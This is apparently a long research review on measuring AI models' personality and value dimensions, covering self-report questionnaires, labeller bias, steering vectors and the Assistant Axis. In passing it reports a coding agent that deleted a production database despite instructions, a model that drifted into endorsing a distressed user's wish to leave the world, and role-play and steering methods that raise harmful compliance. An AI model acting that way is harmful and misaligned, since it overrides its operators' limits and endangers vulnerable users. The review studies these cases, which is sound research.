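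On 31 of the 47 questions with enough repeated answers, Claude's position was outside the range of all 90 national averages. For example, it rated the justifiability of homosexuality 10 out of 10, while the highest national average was 9.02. Pourdavood concludes that Claude holds positions that no human population holds. This exaggerates how unusual Claude is, because it compares a single respondent with averages. A country can only average 9.02 if many of its people answer 10, and each of those people would also be outside the range. Pourdavood acknowledges that the ends of the scales may inflate the result.

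He also rewrote the questions as requests for advice, such as one from a parent whose 19-year-old son has just come out as gay. In some, the user began by saying which of 12 countries they were writing from. A Claude model rated the position implied by each reply, and its ratings closely matched a person's on a sample of 40. Naming a country changed the position by an average of only 0.11 standard deviations, and no country had a significant effect. In three quarters of the comparisons, the position did not change at all. Claude adjusted its tone slightly more, but it left the matter to the user's own culture or values in only 3.5% of replies.

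This does not necessarily contradict Anthropic's finding that Claude varies between languages. Pourdavood wrote his requests in English and measured which side Claude took, while warmth and rigor are mostly about how Claude treats the user and the user's work. Claude could take the same side everywhere and still be gentler about it in Hindi. Testing this would require giving Claude the same requests in several languages and scoring both the position and the manner of its replies.

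### The dispute over uniform profiles

Pourdavood describes two views of uniform advice. Universalists see it as an advantage, because everyone gets advice based on equality and individual autonomy. Pluralists object that it ignores the circumstances in which people have to act. For example, in a country that punishes homosexuality, advice to be open about the son's news could put him in danger. Pluralists in this sense can want Claude to help people deal with their situation without wanting it to endorse harmful practices. Pourdavood argues only that Claude's profile is specific to one culture, that this serves some users better than others, and that its constitution would benefit from input from more of the world. He does not choose between the two views.

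For manner, the case against uniformity is stronger. In *One Model, Many Personalities*, hilaryan (2026), a product manager who builds multilingual AI products, argues that imposing English standards of rigor on every language would itself be a bias. A blunt correction that sounds professional in one language may sound hostile in another, so users could have quite different experiences of a model that scores the same in both. She also thinks that some of the variation almost certainly comes from the text that happened to be available for training, which need not reflect how speakers of a language treat each other. Conversational norms give no reason to keep that part of the variation.

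Even a company that wanted Claude to behave the same way in every language would have to choose a target. Moving every language to zero would make Claude less rigorous in English and less warm in Hindi. The zero point is also only the average of the 20 languages in the study. Choosing the English profile would make one group's expectations the standard for everyone.

Whether readers draw the same conclusions may be a more useful standard than whether scores are equal across languages. Hindi and Russian speakers could read feedback on the same business plan in their own languages and estimate the plan's chance of success. If their estimates match, the difference in warmth is probably harmless, but if the Hindi readers are much more optimistic, there is a good reason to change it.

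hilaryan wants people who live in the affected markets to help make such decisions and sign them off. They will not always agree, and a language is only a rough guide to who they are. People in Lagos, Mumbai and Chicago all write to Claude in English, and a single English profile, however carefully chosen, would treat them as one culture.

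## Checking the dimensions against independent evidence

Before choosing a model's profile for a language or product, people need to know that the profile describes the model rather than the sample or the labeller. Researchers can check whether the same dimensions appear in new data, whether other observers see the same differences between models, and whether a model's scores predict what it does in situations nobody has measured yet. A set of dimensions can pass one of these checks and fail another. For example, the five factors in the questionnaire for AI assistants that Contreras published in June 2026 replicate almost perfectly, but the scores hardly match what people see in the models' replies.

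### Five factors from 300 questions

Contreras wrote new questions because earlier studies of self-report had used personality tests designed for people. A model's answers about its extraversion may fail to match its behaviour only because extraversion is a poor way to describe a language model. He listed 12 habits that AI researchers already discuss, such as agreeing too readily, refusing harmless requests and adding unrequested detail. For each habit, he wrote 20 statements for the models to rate from 1 to 5, and five scenarios in which they chose among four replies. He ran each item 30 times, each time in a new conversation, so that no answer could influence the next.

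He ran the factor analysis on the 240 statements and kept the 100 that belonged clearly to one factor. The five factors are responsiveness (adapting to users and engaging with them), deference (staying within the request and withholding judgement), guardedness (refusing ambiguous requests), boldness (being original and opinionated) and verbosity (preambles, disclaimers and offers of further help).

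To test replication, he extracted the factors from runs 1 to 15 and again from runs 16 to 30. The congruence was at least 0.957 for all five, just above the usual threshold of 0.95. But both halves contain the same 25 models, whose factor scores correlated at 0.965 or more between halves, and nearly identical data will give nearly identical factors. The result shows that models describe themselves consistently, but it is little evidence about whether 25 other models would have the same five factors.

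Leaving out one developer at a time is a harder test. In 13 of Contreras's 17 such analyses, every factor kept a congruence of at least 0.90 with the original. The lowest congruence was 0.61, for verbosity without OpenAI's four models.

Other evidence for the structure is weaker. A five-factor model of all 100 statements had a CFI of only 0.65 in the second half of the runs, when researchers usually want at least 0.90. Contreras also ranked the AI models on the same habit by their answers to the statements and by their answers to the scenarios. The two rankings were unrelated, with an average correlation of −0.07. A model that agrees that it adds extra detail is apparently no more likely to pick the most detailed of four replies. Both formats are self-report, so this is a disagreement between two kinds of self-report, not between self-report and behaviour.

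### What people and model judges saw

For the behaviour samples, Contreras wrote 20 everyday requests, four for each factor. One asks for restaurant recommendations, where a bold model could state a firm opinion. Each of the 25 models answered every request five times, giving 2,500 responses. Three model judges (Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro) rated the responses on all five factors, but no judge rated responses from its own developer's models. A group of 151 people also rated 300 of the responses, giving 906 ratings. The table gives the correlations across the models.

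| Factor | Self-report and people | Self-report and judges | People and judges |
|---|---|---|---|
| Responsiveness | 0.18 | 0.53 | 0.59 |
| Deference | −0.10 | 0.14 | 0.25 |
| Guardedness | −0.14 | −0.11 | 0.63 |
| Boldness | 0.10 | −0.11 | 0.55 |
| Verbosity | 0.40 | 0.20 | 0.53 |
| Average | 0.09 | 0.13 | 0.51 |

Low correlations with people's ratings could simply mean that the ratings are noisy, and two people who rated the same response did agree only modestly. Contreras therefore split each model's ratings into random halves many times and compared the halves. This gave a reliability between 0.31 and 0.62, where 1 would mean no noise. Noise in either measure limits how strongly the two can correlate:

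highest expected correlation = √(reliability of self-report × reliability of ratings)

The limits are between 0.55 and 0.78, well above most of the correlations in the first column. Dividing a correlation by its limit estimates what it would be without noise. For guardedness this gives −0.14/0.78 = −0.18, which is still weak, so noise can't explain the lack of a match.

Guardedness is the most informative case because people's ratings were most reliable there and agreed most closely with the judges' ratings. Observers evidently see stable differences in how cautious models are that the models' own descriptions don't reflect. Llama 4 Maverick described itself as slightly less guarded than average, while people rated it 1.9 standard deviations above average.

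The average correlation of 0.51 between people and judges is encouraging for researchers who use models as labellers, but the correlation for deference was only 0.25. With 25 models, that could be due to chance, and even the judges agreed poorly with one another about deference. Contreras also chose the 300 responses to cover low, middle and high scores from the judges, which makes agreement easier to find than it would be among typical responses.

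### The exceptions: verbosity and responsiveness

Verbosity is the only factor on which self-report comes close to people's ratings. Its correlation of 0.40 is 71% of the highest that the noise allows. The correlation was also positive within 13 of the 20 individual requests. But the 95% interval for the overall correlation runs from −0.18 to 0.70, and Contreras estimates that confirming a correlation of this size would take about 50 models. Verbosity also depended more than any other factor on a single developer's models.

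Self-reported verbosity correlated at only 0.12 with the length of the responses, at 0.26 with the number of disclaimers and at 0.35 with the number of offers to do more. People's ratings of verbosity correlated at 0.44 with length and 0.41 with disclaimers, so they seem to be partly responding to this unrequested material. The judges' ratings correlated at 0.87 with length, so they reflected little more than how long the responses were.

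The models' self-reports of responsiveness matched the judges' ratings (0.53) much better than they matched people's (0.18), although people and judges agreed with each other. This factor draws on 11 of the 12 original habits and broadly describes a good assistant. The judges and the models that answered the questionnaire may have learned the same idea of a good assistant in training. The match between self-reports and judges rose to 0.67 after Contreras controlled for length, formatting and exclamation marks, so these don't explain it.

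If a single quality lay behind all three measures, the correlation between self-report and people would be at least as large as the product of the other two correlations. Suppose self-report, judges and people have loadings *a*, *b* and *c* on that quality. Self-report and people then correlate at *ac*. The product of the other two correlations, *ab* and *bc*, is *acb*², which can't exceed *ac*. Here the product is about 0.32 and the observed correlation is 0.18, which suggests that self-report and judges share something that people don't.

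With only 25 models, however, the shortfall could be due to chance. The direct comparison of 0.53 with 0.18 gave a p-value of 0.04, but such a gap could have appeared on any of five factors. If the five tests were independent, chance alone would produce at least one result under 0.05 about 23% of the time. Even so, a company that checked its questionnaire only against model judges would have thought responsiveness well supported, and would have needed to involve people to find out otherwise.

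### Did the prompts create the five values?

*Generative Psycho-Lexical Approach for Constructing Value Systems in Large Language Models* (ACL 2025) looks for values in models' answers to requests for advice instead of using self-report. The researchers used language models to extract 123 values, such as equity, adventure and logic, from existing collections of model output. They wrote one advice question for each value and put all the questions to 33 models, mostly small open ones. Another language model scored how far each answer supported or opposed each value. PCA on the scores gave five factors, which were social responsibility, risk-taking, rule-following, self-competence and rationality.

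Each model answered under 21 prompts, which made 693 rows. One prompt only told the model that it was a helpful assistant. The other 20 were the value anchors from the study by Rozen and colleagues, so most of the rows describe models playing a role.

The researchers argue that this can't bias the structure, because favouring one value doesn't determine how the others correlate. But a prompt can move several values at once. Suppose boldness and thrill-seeking are unrelated across the 33 models, and each has a variance of 1. If two of the 21 prompts raise both by 3 points, the two values correlate at 0.44 over the whole table. This correlation comes entirely from how the models portray an adventurous person.

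Second, the researchers argue that their factors correlate only weakly or moderately with Schwartz's values. That is true of rationality, whose correlations are all below 0.5. But risk-taking correlates at −0.78 with security, −0.72 with conformity and 0.60 with self-direction, so it looks a lot like Schwartz's own contrast between openness to change and conservation. The prompts probably contributed much more to risk-taking than to rationality, though rationality depends on only four values. Models might also show the contrast without any prompting. Subtracting each prompt's average before the PCA, as with the task averages earlier, would show how much of the contrast remains.

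The study's own checks gave mixed results. When the researchers derived the factors from half the data and tested them on the other half, the CFI, a common measure of fit, was 0.68. It was 0.56 for Schwartz's four broad values and 0.23 for his ten narrower ones, so the new system fitted better, but still badly. On RMSEA, another common measure, it did slightly worse than both. The new system had an advantage in these comparisons because its factors came from the same models and prompts used to test it, whereas a program assigned the 123 values to Schwartz's categories by similarity of meaning.

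A second set of prompts, designed to provoke unsafe answers, gave similar profiles, with an average correlation of 0.87 between a model's two sets of five scores. This doesn't show that the scores distinguish between models, because each model's two profiles would also correlate strongly if every model scored high on social responsibility and low on risk-taking.

The safety test comes closest to predicting behaviour. Using the five scores, a simple classifier correctly guessed which of two models was safer 87% of the time, compared with 81% and 74% for the two versions of Schwartz's list. The margins of error are 9 to 16 points, so these differences could be due to chance. A more serious problem is that the researchers measured the values in the models' answers to the safety benchmark's own prompts. A model that declines to help with a crime gets a good safety score and also expresses responsibility,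 so the value scores and safety scores were probably measuring the same kind of behaviour.

### Self-ratings on 464 trait pairs

Prama, Beauregard and colleagues (2026), in *Self-reported archetypes and behavioral failures in Large Language Models*, asked 22 models to rate their usual behaviour from 0 to 100 between 464 pairs of opposites, such as "orderly" and "chaotic", with a separate call for each rating. Prama and colleagues then placed every model on six axes that earlier researchers had derived from the public's ratings of 2,000 fictional characters. The three main axes run from Fool to Hero, from Angel to Demon and from Traditionalist to Adventurer. Because these axes describe how fictional characters differ, the study can't show that they are the main ways in which models differ.

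Most of the commercial models scored as Heroes and Angels. The closest matches for GPT-5.0 included Data, the android in *Star Trek*, while the open model Qwen2.5-32B leaned towards Fool and Demon and resembled Macbeth. Prama and colleagues also predicted each of a model's 464 ratings from the other 463, based on how traits go together in the fictional characters. The predictions correlated with the actual ratings at 0.76 to 0.87 for the group they call closed-source, and at 0.49 or less for the open models, with several correlations close to zero.

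The paper concludes that the closed models have more coherent and human-like pictures of themselves. Random variation could explain part of the difference, because each rating is a single answer, whereas Contreras averaged 30 answers for each. The paper is also inconsistent about the temperature setting, which controls how random the answers are. It gives 1.0 for all models in one place and 0 for the closed models in another. If the closed models were run at 0, their ratings had less random noise, which alone would make their profiles look more coherent.

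Prama and colleagues rely on news reports to link the models' self-ratings to failures. Nearly all the models rated themselves as knowledgeable, and the researchers contrast this with cases in which lawyers filed court documents with citations that a chatbot had invented. Many models also rated themselves as careful and obedient. Here the researchers cite an April 2026 incident in which a company's founder reported that a coding agent running on Claude had deleted the firm's production database in nine seconds, despite instructions not to run destructive commands.

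Such incidents show that a model that describes itself favourably can still do damage. They don't show whether the models that call themselves most careful do less damage, because nobody measured how often each of the 22 models fails. Even that measurement might not help for knowledge, because almost every model rates itself near the same end of the scale, which leaves too little variation to correlate with failure rates.

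### Predicting choices from value rankings

The value-conflict scenarios mentioned earlier come from *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models* (2025), by Zhang, Sleight and colleagues. The researchers drew 150,000 random pairs from Huang and colleagues' list of values and had language models write requests that set the two values in a pair against each other. In one, a user about to address the board asks for a paragraph promising, without caveats, that moving to cloud computing will halve the firm's IT costs. Other versions of a request push the assistant towards one of the two values. Twelve models answered the requests. For each request, Claude 4 Opus wrote a scale of possible answers from 0 (strongly against a value) to 6 (strongly for it), and an automated grader placed the models' answers on it.

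Zhang, Sleight and colleagues started with more than 300,000 requests and selected the 43,960 on which the twelve models disagreed most. They kept a request if the standard deviation of the models' scores on at least one of the two values was 1.5 or more. The models' priorities differed by developer. Claude models tended to put ethical responsibility first, Gemini models tended to put emotional depth first, and OpenAI's models and Grok favoured efficiency. These differences are larger than users would notice in ordinary conversations, because the selection removed requests that all the models answer alike.

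Tim, a researcher who describes his results on the Alignment Forum, a site for AI safety research, used the 43,960 requests to test whether a model's past choices predict new ones. He treated each request as a contest between two values and gave every value a strength θ for each model. In this Bradley–Terry model, the probability that value A wins against value B is

P(A wins) = 1 / (1 + e<sup>−(θ<sub>A</sub> − θ<sub>B</sub>)</sup>)

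An extra term accounts for requests that push the model towards one side. Grok-4 had a strength of 3.69 for "dramatic craft" and −3.41 for "narrative restraint", a gap of 7.10, so dramatic craft should win more than 99.9% of the time. GPT-4.1-mini had a gap of 1.73, which gives about 85%.

Tim fitted the strengths to a random 90% of the requests, predicted the winners in the other 10%, and repeated this 50 times. The predictions were right 88.1% of the time for Grok-4 and 85.6% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but only 63.9% for GPT-4o, 62.6% for o3 and 62.4% for o4-mini, where guessing would give 50%. The high figures are impressive given that each value appears in only about 27 requests on average. They may still be somewhat too high, because a random split can put one version of a dilemma in the 90% and another version in the 10%. The low figures may arise because the models' priorities change with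 the context, or because their answers balance the two values so evenly that the winner is nearly random.

A harder test used Petri, Anthropic's open-source auditing tool, in which one model holds a multi-turn conversation with another and a grader scores the transcript. Tim tried 20 pairs of values, favouring those with large gaps in strength, four times each on four models whose choices had been fairly predictable. For each model, the stronger value won more often than chance, though least clearly for GPT-4.1-mini, where the gaps were smaller. Comparing models by their profiles relies on predicting which of two models will lean further towards a value, and those predictions worked for some pairs of models but not for others.

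The rankings did little to help predict refusals. Tim rewrote borderline requests to appeal to values that a model ranked highly. For example, Grok-4 ranked "academic excellence" highly, so he had the user talk about exams. This mostly made no difference. Grok-4 accepted more of the requests that Claude had written, but not more of the handwritten ones, and Tim says the effect may be noise. He thinks training has given models something like fixed rules about refusing, which override their other priorities. A model's score for caution in everyday advice may therefore be of little help in predicting what it will refuse to do.

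Researchers could test an axis in much the same way. For example, they could compute the axis without any conversations about home repairs. They could then use Opus 4.7's lean towards caution to predict how much more often it will warn users about home repairs than Sonnet 4.6 will, and count the warnings to check.

### Which dimensions recur

The studies used different data, so a theme that appears in several of them deserves more trust than one that appears in only one. The table groups their dimensions under three common themes.

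| Study | Data | Caution | Deference | Length | Other dimensions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Labels on chats with three Claude models | Caution pole | Deference pole | Depth vs. Brevity | Warmth vs. Rigor, Candor vs. Execution |
| Zhao and colleagues | Records of agents' work, 80 models | – | – | Talkative | Planful, Deliberate, Responsible, Energetic, Absolutist |
| Contreras | Questionnaire answers, 25 models | Guardedness | Deference | Verbosity | Responsiveness, Boldness |
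| *Generative Psycho-Lexical Approach* | Labels on advice, 33 models under 21 prompts | Risk-taking, reversed | Rule-following, loosely | – | Social responsibility, Self-competence, Rationality |
| Prama and colleagues | Self-ratings, 22 models | – | – | – | Hero, Angel and Traditionalist axes, and three weaker ones |
| Geng and colleagues | Internal activity, one model | – | – | – | Social warmth, Intellectual competence |

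Caution and length each appear in three studies. Deference appears clearly in two, not counting rule-following, which is more about order and prudence than about doing what a user wants. Warmth is harder to match across studies. It is a pole in Anthropic's study and a component in Geng's, and the "responsible" factor for agents includes words such as "please", but Contreras's statements about friendliness did not form their own factor. The contrast between candor and execution appears only in Claude's chats, and planning appears only in the work of agents.

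These themes recur partly because of what researchers chose to measure. Contreras wrote 20 statements about refusing and 20 about adding detail because researchers in the field already worried about both, so factors for guardedness and verbosity were likely. The system of five values has no dimension for length because its 123 labels are all values, and length isn't a value. A theme is better supported when it appears in a study that wasn't designed to find it, as length did in the records of agents.

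The studies also differ on how the themes are related. In Claude's chats, deference and caution are opposite ends of one axis, while Contreras has a separate factor for each. His figures leave the relation unclear, because the two factors correlate at only 0.09 but the models' scores on them correlate at −0.64. The second figure would fit Anthropic's axis, since models that call themselves deferential tend to call themselves less guarded.

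Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 appear in both studies, which allows a rough comparison. In Anthropic's labels, both lean towards deference and away from caution. In Contreras's study, both described themselves as much less guarded than average, with Sonnet 4.6 the least guarded of all 25 models. But people's ratings put Opus 4.6 slightly on the guarded side. The comparison groups also differ, since Anthropic compared three Claude models and Contreras compared 25 models from 17 developers. To find out whether "caution" and "guardedness" are the same dimension, researchers would have to score the same replies on both.

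### Does the labeller supply the pattern?

Two labels can also be correlated because the labeller expects them to be. A labeller that associates friendliness with sloppy thinking may overlook the rigor in a warm reply. Suppose half of all replies are warm and, independently, half are rigorous. If the labeller misses the rigor in 30% of the replies that have both qualities, and makes no other mistakes, the labels correlate at −0.15. Like other systematic errors, this one would appear in both halves if the data were split.

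The anthropologists Richard Shweder and Roy D'Andrade raised this objection to ratings of people in 1980. They argued that observers who rate someone from memory fill the gaps with their beliefs about which traits are similar. The correlations among the ratings then reflect how the observers think about personality, and perhaps reveal little about how the people they rated behave.

Language models have learned many of these beliefs. Geng and colleagues had Qwen 2.5-7B-Instruct describe how people at either end of 385 trait scales, such as joyful and miserable, would behave in various situations, and recorded how its internal activity differed between the two ends. They calculated how similar these differences were for every pair of scales, and compared the results with the correlations between scales in the public's ratings of fictional characters, taken from the same website that Prama and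 colleagues used. The two sets of correlations matched at 0.77. The instructions named characters as examples, so the model could have drawn on what it had read about them, but for 220 of the scales the match was still 0.64 without names, compared with 0.78 with them. A labeller with these beliefs could infer encouragement from warmth without finding any encouragement in the text.

One answer is that the beliefs may be right. If warm people usually are encouraging, accurate labels will match the stereotype just as biased ones will, so we can't tell from the match alone whether the labels are accurate or biased. A second answer is that the original objection was about memory, whereas a model labeller has the text in front of it. Having the text helps with a short reply and a few labels, but with a long conversation and 339 labels to decide on, the labeller may well rely on its expectations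 instead.

Prama and colleagues tested Qwen2.5-7B, which is from the same series and the same size as the model Geng and colleagues used. Its self-ratings followed the pattern in the fictional characters only weakly (0.30). The two figures measure different things, but the contrast suggests that a model can contain the pattern of which traits go together without applying it to every rating.

It is also uncertain how much structure word meanings alone could supply. In *Machine learning methods fail to provide cohesive atheoretical construction of personality traits*, Bouguettaya and Stuart (2025) used a program to group 2,818 trait adjectives by meaning. The tightest of the six groups contained words such as "unlovable" and "incompetent", and overall the groups did not resemble the Big Five. This is weak evidence against the idea that ratings merely reproduce word meanings. However, they chose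 the number of groups by trial and error, and they cite earlier work that recovered three of the five traits from language alone.

The warmth–rigor axis is another clue that the labeller didn't simply impose the human pattern on Claude's replies. In that pattern, and in Qwen's internal activity, warmth and intellectual competence are separate dimensions, so a labeller imposing it would have no reason to put warmth and rigor at opposite ends of one axis. But rigor isn't the same as competence, and the labeller could also have picked up people's stereotype of the brilliant but cold expert.

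Experiments can settle more than these arguments can. The simplest is to request one label per call, so that the labeller never sees its other decisions. Doing this for the whole July 2026 study would take about 105 million calls, but 20 labels on 2,000 conversations would take only 40,000. If warmth and rigor were less opposed with separate calls than when the labeller marked the same conversations in one pass, part of the trade-off came from the labelling. Separate calls wouldn't remove all of the labelling effect, since a friendly tone could still affect how the labeller judges rigor. Prama and colleagues used a separate call for every trait, and the closed models' ratings of different traits were still related much as people would expect.

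Countable measures don't depend on a labeller's judgement. For the bakery plan, a program could count compliments, corrected figures and requests for sources, then check whether replies with more compliments contain fewer corrections. The counts also need checking. Contreras counted phrases that usually signal a refusal, but people rated the models that used more of them as less guarded (−0.42), so he didn't use that count to measure guardedness.

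Researchers can also test the labeller by editing the replies. They could take 500 answers to business plans, add two friendly sentences to each without changing the analysis, and have the labeller mark both versions. The labeller should find rigor equally often in both. If the rate falls from 60% in the originals to 42% in the edited versions, the labeller is missing 30% of the rigor in the friendlier replies, which is the error that produced the false correlation of −0.15.

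## What a few dimensions leave out

Much of the variation that the four Claude axes leave out is noise or detail that few readers would miss, but they can also leave out the behaviour that matters most to a safety team or a company choosing a model.

### Rare behaviour

A label for going along with a user's plan to stop taking prescribed medicine might apply to 1 in 10,000 responses. Its variance is p(1 − p), where p is the share of responses it applies to, or about 0.0001. A label that applies to half of all responses has a variance of 0.25, 2,500 times as large, so including the rare label adds almost nothing to the variance that PCA explains.

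Standardising gives both columns a variance of 1, but the rare label still hardly affects the main axes. Even if responses with the label averaged two standard deviations towards the deferential end of an axis, the label's loading on that axis would be about 0.02, and the axis would explain 0.04% of the label's variance. Standardising also magnifies mistakes, because a tick for the rare label is now 100 standard deviations above average, compared with 1 for the common label. In a sample as large as Anthropic's, a label this rare would have about 31 ticks. If two such labels were both ticked in the same four conversations, perhaps because the labeller misread them, the labels would correlate at 0.13 and could form a small axis of their own.

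A model's profile would also barely change if the behaviour became much more common. If a new version went along with such plans ten times as often, and each of these conversations was two standard deviations towards deference, its average would move by 0.0009 × 2 = 0.0018 standard deviations. That is less than the standard error of 0.003 for a model with 103,000 conversations. A simple count would rise from about 10 conversations to 103, which would be easy to notice. Labels like "dominance" and "amorality" are useful for the same reason, and they led Huang and colleagues to suspected attempts to get round Claude's safeguards.

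### Behaviour that depends on the situation

Two models can have the same profile but behave differently in the situations that matter. In this invented example, 10% of conversations are about medicine and 10% are about law, and the numbers are average caution scores.

| Model | Medicine | Law | Everything else | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | 0 | 0 | 0.2 |
| B | 0 | 2 | 0 | 0.2 |

Suppose one model scores 2 standard deviations on medicine and 0 on law, and another scores 0 on medicine and 2 on law. A clinic should choose the first and a law firm the second, but the two models have the same overall score. Adjusting for topic doesn't help, because it subtracts the topic average of 1 from every score. Each model is then one standard deviation above average on one topic and one below on the other, so both have an overall score of zero.

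Behaviour can also change during a conversation. *The Assistant Axis* reports a test in which a simulated user in distress grew attached to the open model Llama 3.3 70B. The model answered carefully at first, but many messages later it endorsed the user's wish to leave the world behind. A labeller who marks whole conversations might tick "responsibility" for the early replies and "accommodation" for the late ones. The conversation would then fall near the middle of the axis from deference to caution, along with thousands of harmless ones.

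### Truth and action

A label for candor records how candid a reply sounds. If the assistant tells the bakery owner "I can't be sure, but shops like yours usually spend 40% of their sales on rent", the labeller can tick "intellectual humility" even if the figure is badly wrong. The labeller wouldn't tick it for a reply that stated the correct figure without hedging. "Accuracy" has the same limit, because a labeller without access to the accounts can tell that the assistant was careful with numbers but not whether the numbers are right.

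A high candor score can be a sign of more mistakes. Suppose one model makes an error in 10% of conversations and admits half of them, while another makes an error in 4% and admits them all. The first admits errors in 5% of conversations and the second in 4%, so the less honest model looks more candid. This could affect the finding that Claude is most candid in Dutch, which Anthropic links to Claude owning up to its errors. Claude may be more honest about its errors in Dutch, or it may make more of them. To find out, someone would have to check the answers for errors and calculate what share Claude admitted.

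Labels on conversations can also miss what an assistant does with tools. An agent that writes "I checked the backup before deleting anything" sounds responsible whether or not it checked. A labeller who reads only the messages never sees the command log, which has the evidence. Yap (2026), in *Behavioral Steering in a 35B MoE Language Model via SAE-Decoded Probe Vectors*, instead counted how often an agent asked the user for help and how often it ran code, searched the web or opened a file. Such counts don't depend on what the agent says it did, but they can't show whether running the code was a good idea.

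### The case for a summary

Comparing 20 languages on all 339 labels produces 6,780 averages, and few people would read them all. Four axes reduce them to 80 positions. A team that sees an unexpected lean towards caution can then go back to the labels, the notes on behaviour and finally the conversations, starting with those that contribute most.

An axis can also reveal a broad shift that developers could miss if they watched only individual labels. Suppose a new version of a model raises each of 30 warm labels by 0.05 standard deviations, and a company labels 2,000 conversations from each version. For a single label, the shift is only 1.6 times its standard error, which could easily be chance. If the 30 labels correlate at 0.1 with each other, their sum shifts by 0.14 standard deviations, more than four times its standard error.

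The summary is useful, but a company should publish other figures with it. The first is a count of how often rare but important labels appeared, along with the number of conversations searched. If none appeared in 10,000 conversations, the true rate could still be as high as about 3 in 10,000, using the usual 95% confidence limit.

Readers also need profiles by task, and a large sample can usually provide them. With 1,000 conversations about medicine per model, the standard error of each model's position on that topic is about 0.03. Anthropic's *How people ask Claude for personal guidance* (2026) takes this approach with a single habit, giving excessive praise or validation. It started from a random sample of a million conversations, found that people asked for personal guidance in roughly 6% of them, and compared how often Claude showed the habit on different topics.

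Some behaviour is so rare in ordinary use that researchers have to provoke it, and a profile based on everyday requests would not predict it. In *The Assistant Axis*, three open models gave harmful answers 0.5% to 4.5% of the time when asked harmful questions directly, and 65% to 89% of the time when first told to play a character likely to comply.

### How to find a direction inside a model

So far, an axis has been a summary of replies. It might also correspond to something in the model that produces them, which researchers with access to the model's internal activity can investigate. As a model processes text, each layer represents every token as a list of numbers called activations (3,584 of them in Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct).

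To find a direction for warmth, researchers average the activations for warm replies, do the same for other replies, and subtract:

v = average of h over warm replies − average of h over other replies

Here h is the list of activations. If each list had only two numbers, and the averages were (3, 1) for warm replies and (1, 2) for the others, the direction would be (2, −1). A new reply with activations (4, 1) would score 4 × 2 − 1 × 1 = 7, and one with (1, 3) would score −1. This is like scoring a reply on an axis, with activations in place of labels. Researchers often get the two groups of replies by prompting for the trait and against it. *Training-Free Task Vectors for LLM Behavioral Control* (2026) then uses a language model to discard replies that are incoherent or don't match the intended behaviour.

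Researchers test the direction by steering, which means adding a multiple of it, αv, to the activations h while the model is writing. If replies get warmer as α increases and cooler when α is negative, the direction affects warmth rather than merely correlating with it.

The test matters because a direction can predict a trait without controlling it. Yap found two directions in a Qwen model with 35 billion parameters, one for willingness to take risks and one for eagerness to use tools. Each explained about 79% of the variance in whether a prompt called for a high or low level of its trait. Adding enough of the tool direction raised tool calls from 1.3 to 4.3 per task, mostly through web searches. Adding the risk direction only made the model do less.

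### Value vectors and persona vectors

*Dual Mechanisms of Value Expression* (2025) had three small open models answer 26,334 real user requests with and without a system prompt assigning the model a value. GPT-4o-mini sorted the replies by whether they expressed each of Schwartz's ten values. The sorted replies gave two vectors per value, one from the prompted replies and one from the unprompted replies.

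When the researchers added either kind of vector to Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, the model scored higher on the chosen value. On a questionnaire with fixed answers on a six-point scale, the average increase was 1.74 points with the unprompted vectors and 2.21 with the prompted ones. When the model answered in its own words and GPT-4o scored the answers from 0 to 10, the increases were only 0.98 and 1.04 points. The effect was more than a third of the scale on the questionnaire but about a tenth in the model's own words, so a researcher who had used only the questionnaire would have overestimated it.

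The two vectors for each of the ten values overlapped, and in a PCA on the shared parts, the first two components explained 72.5% of the variance. This figure can't be compared with Anthropic's 15%, because PCA on ten vectors gives at most nine components, so the first two would explain at least 22% of the variance whatever the vectors were.

The prompted vectors also differed from the unprompted ones in a way that had little to do with values. The difference was similar for all ten values, and adding the average difference made the model follow its prompt more closely, even when the prompt told it not to hold a value. For harmful requests, adding it helped attacks succeed up to 98% of the time within nine attempts. A researcher who finds a "warmth" direction by prompting for warmth could therefore end up with a direction that partly represents obedience.

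Anthropic's persona vectors (Chen, Arditi and colleagues, 2025) use the same subtraction for character traits. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) explains that the procedure is automatic and needs only a plain-language description of the trait. *Where is the Mind?* (Beckmann and Butlin, 2026) reports that Chen and colleagues found vectors for evil, sycophancy and hallucination in Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, and for optimism, impoliteness, apathy and humour in further analyses. Adding a vector brought out the trait, and subtracting it suppressed the trait.

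The vectors also helped to explain why a model trained into a narrow bad habit, such as writing insecure code, can become malicious in unrelated conversations. Chen and colleagues could use the vectors to predict and control such shifts. Anthropic hopes to trace the value axes to training in a similar way. Unlike with the value axes, though, researchers choose a trait before they look for its persona vector, so finding one doesn't show that the trait is among the main ways in which replies differ.

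Persona vectors aren't independent of each other. Beckmann and Butlin note that they shift together during training. *Controllable and explainable personality sliders for LLMs at inference time* (2026) reports that vectors for different personality traits overlap, so they interfere with each other when several are added at once. A developer who steered a model towards warmth might change its other traits too.

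### The Assistant Axis

*The Assistant Axis*, which Lu, Gallagher and colleagues published in January 2026, starts from the roles its models played, not from a single trait. The first component across the 275 roles was nearly the same in Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B, with correlations above 0.92. Roles such as bard and ghost were at one end, and evaluator and consultant were at the other. The models' ordinary assistant character was near the evaluator and consultant end of this component, but between the extremes on the others. The researchers then defined the Assistant Axis as the average for the ordinary assistant minus the average for the roles.

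The researchers confirmed by steering the models that this direction affects behaviour. When pushed away from the assistant end, the models more often claimed to be someone else, and Qwen invented a birthplace and years of work experience. Pushing them towards the assistant end made them less likely to answer harmful questions in character.

The models also moved along the axis without steering. In simulated conversations of up to 15 turns, they stayed near the assistant end when discussing coding or writing, but drifted away when a user discussed emotional problems or pressed them about their own nature. The researchers countered this drift with activation capping, which sets a minimum position on the axis and moves activations back to it whenever they fall below. In Qwen and Llama, capping cut harmful answers to the role-play attacks by nearly 60% without lowering scores on four tests of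 ability.

Even this axis leaves out much. The roles of angel and demon are about equally far from the assistant, but a model playing the demon gave more harmful answers. The later components also differ more across models. Qwen's third component runs from caregiver and counsellor to hacker and robot, a range the researchers tentatively label "empathetic" to "blunt". It is the study's closest match to a contrast between warmth and rigor, but Llama's third component resembles it only moderately (0.56) and Gemma's hardly at all.

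### Do labelled axes match internal directions?

Nobody seems to have published a direct comparison between axes extracted from labelled replies and directions in the same model's activations for those replies, whether for the four Claude axes or any others. Outsiders can't make this comparison for Claude because they have no access to its activations.

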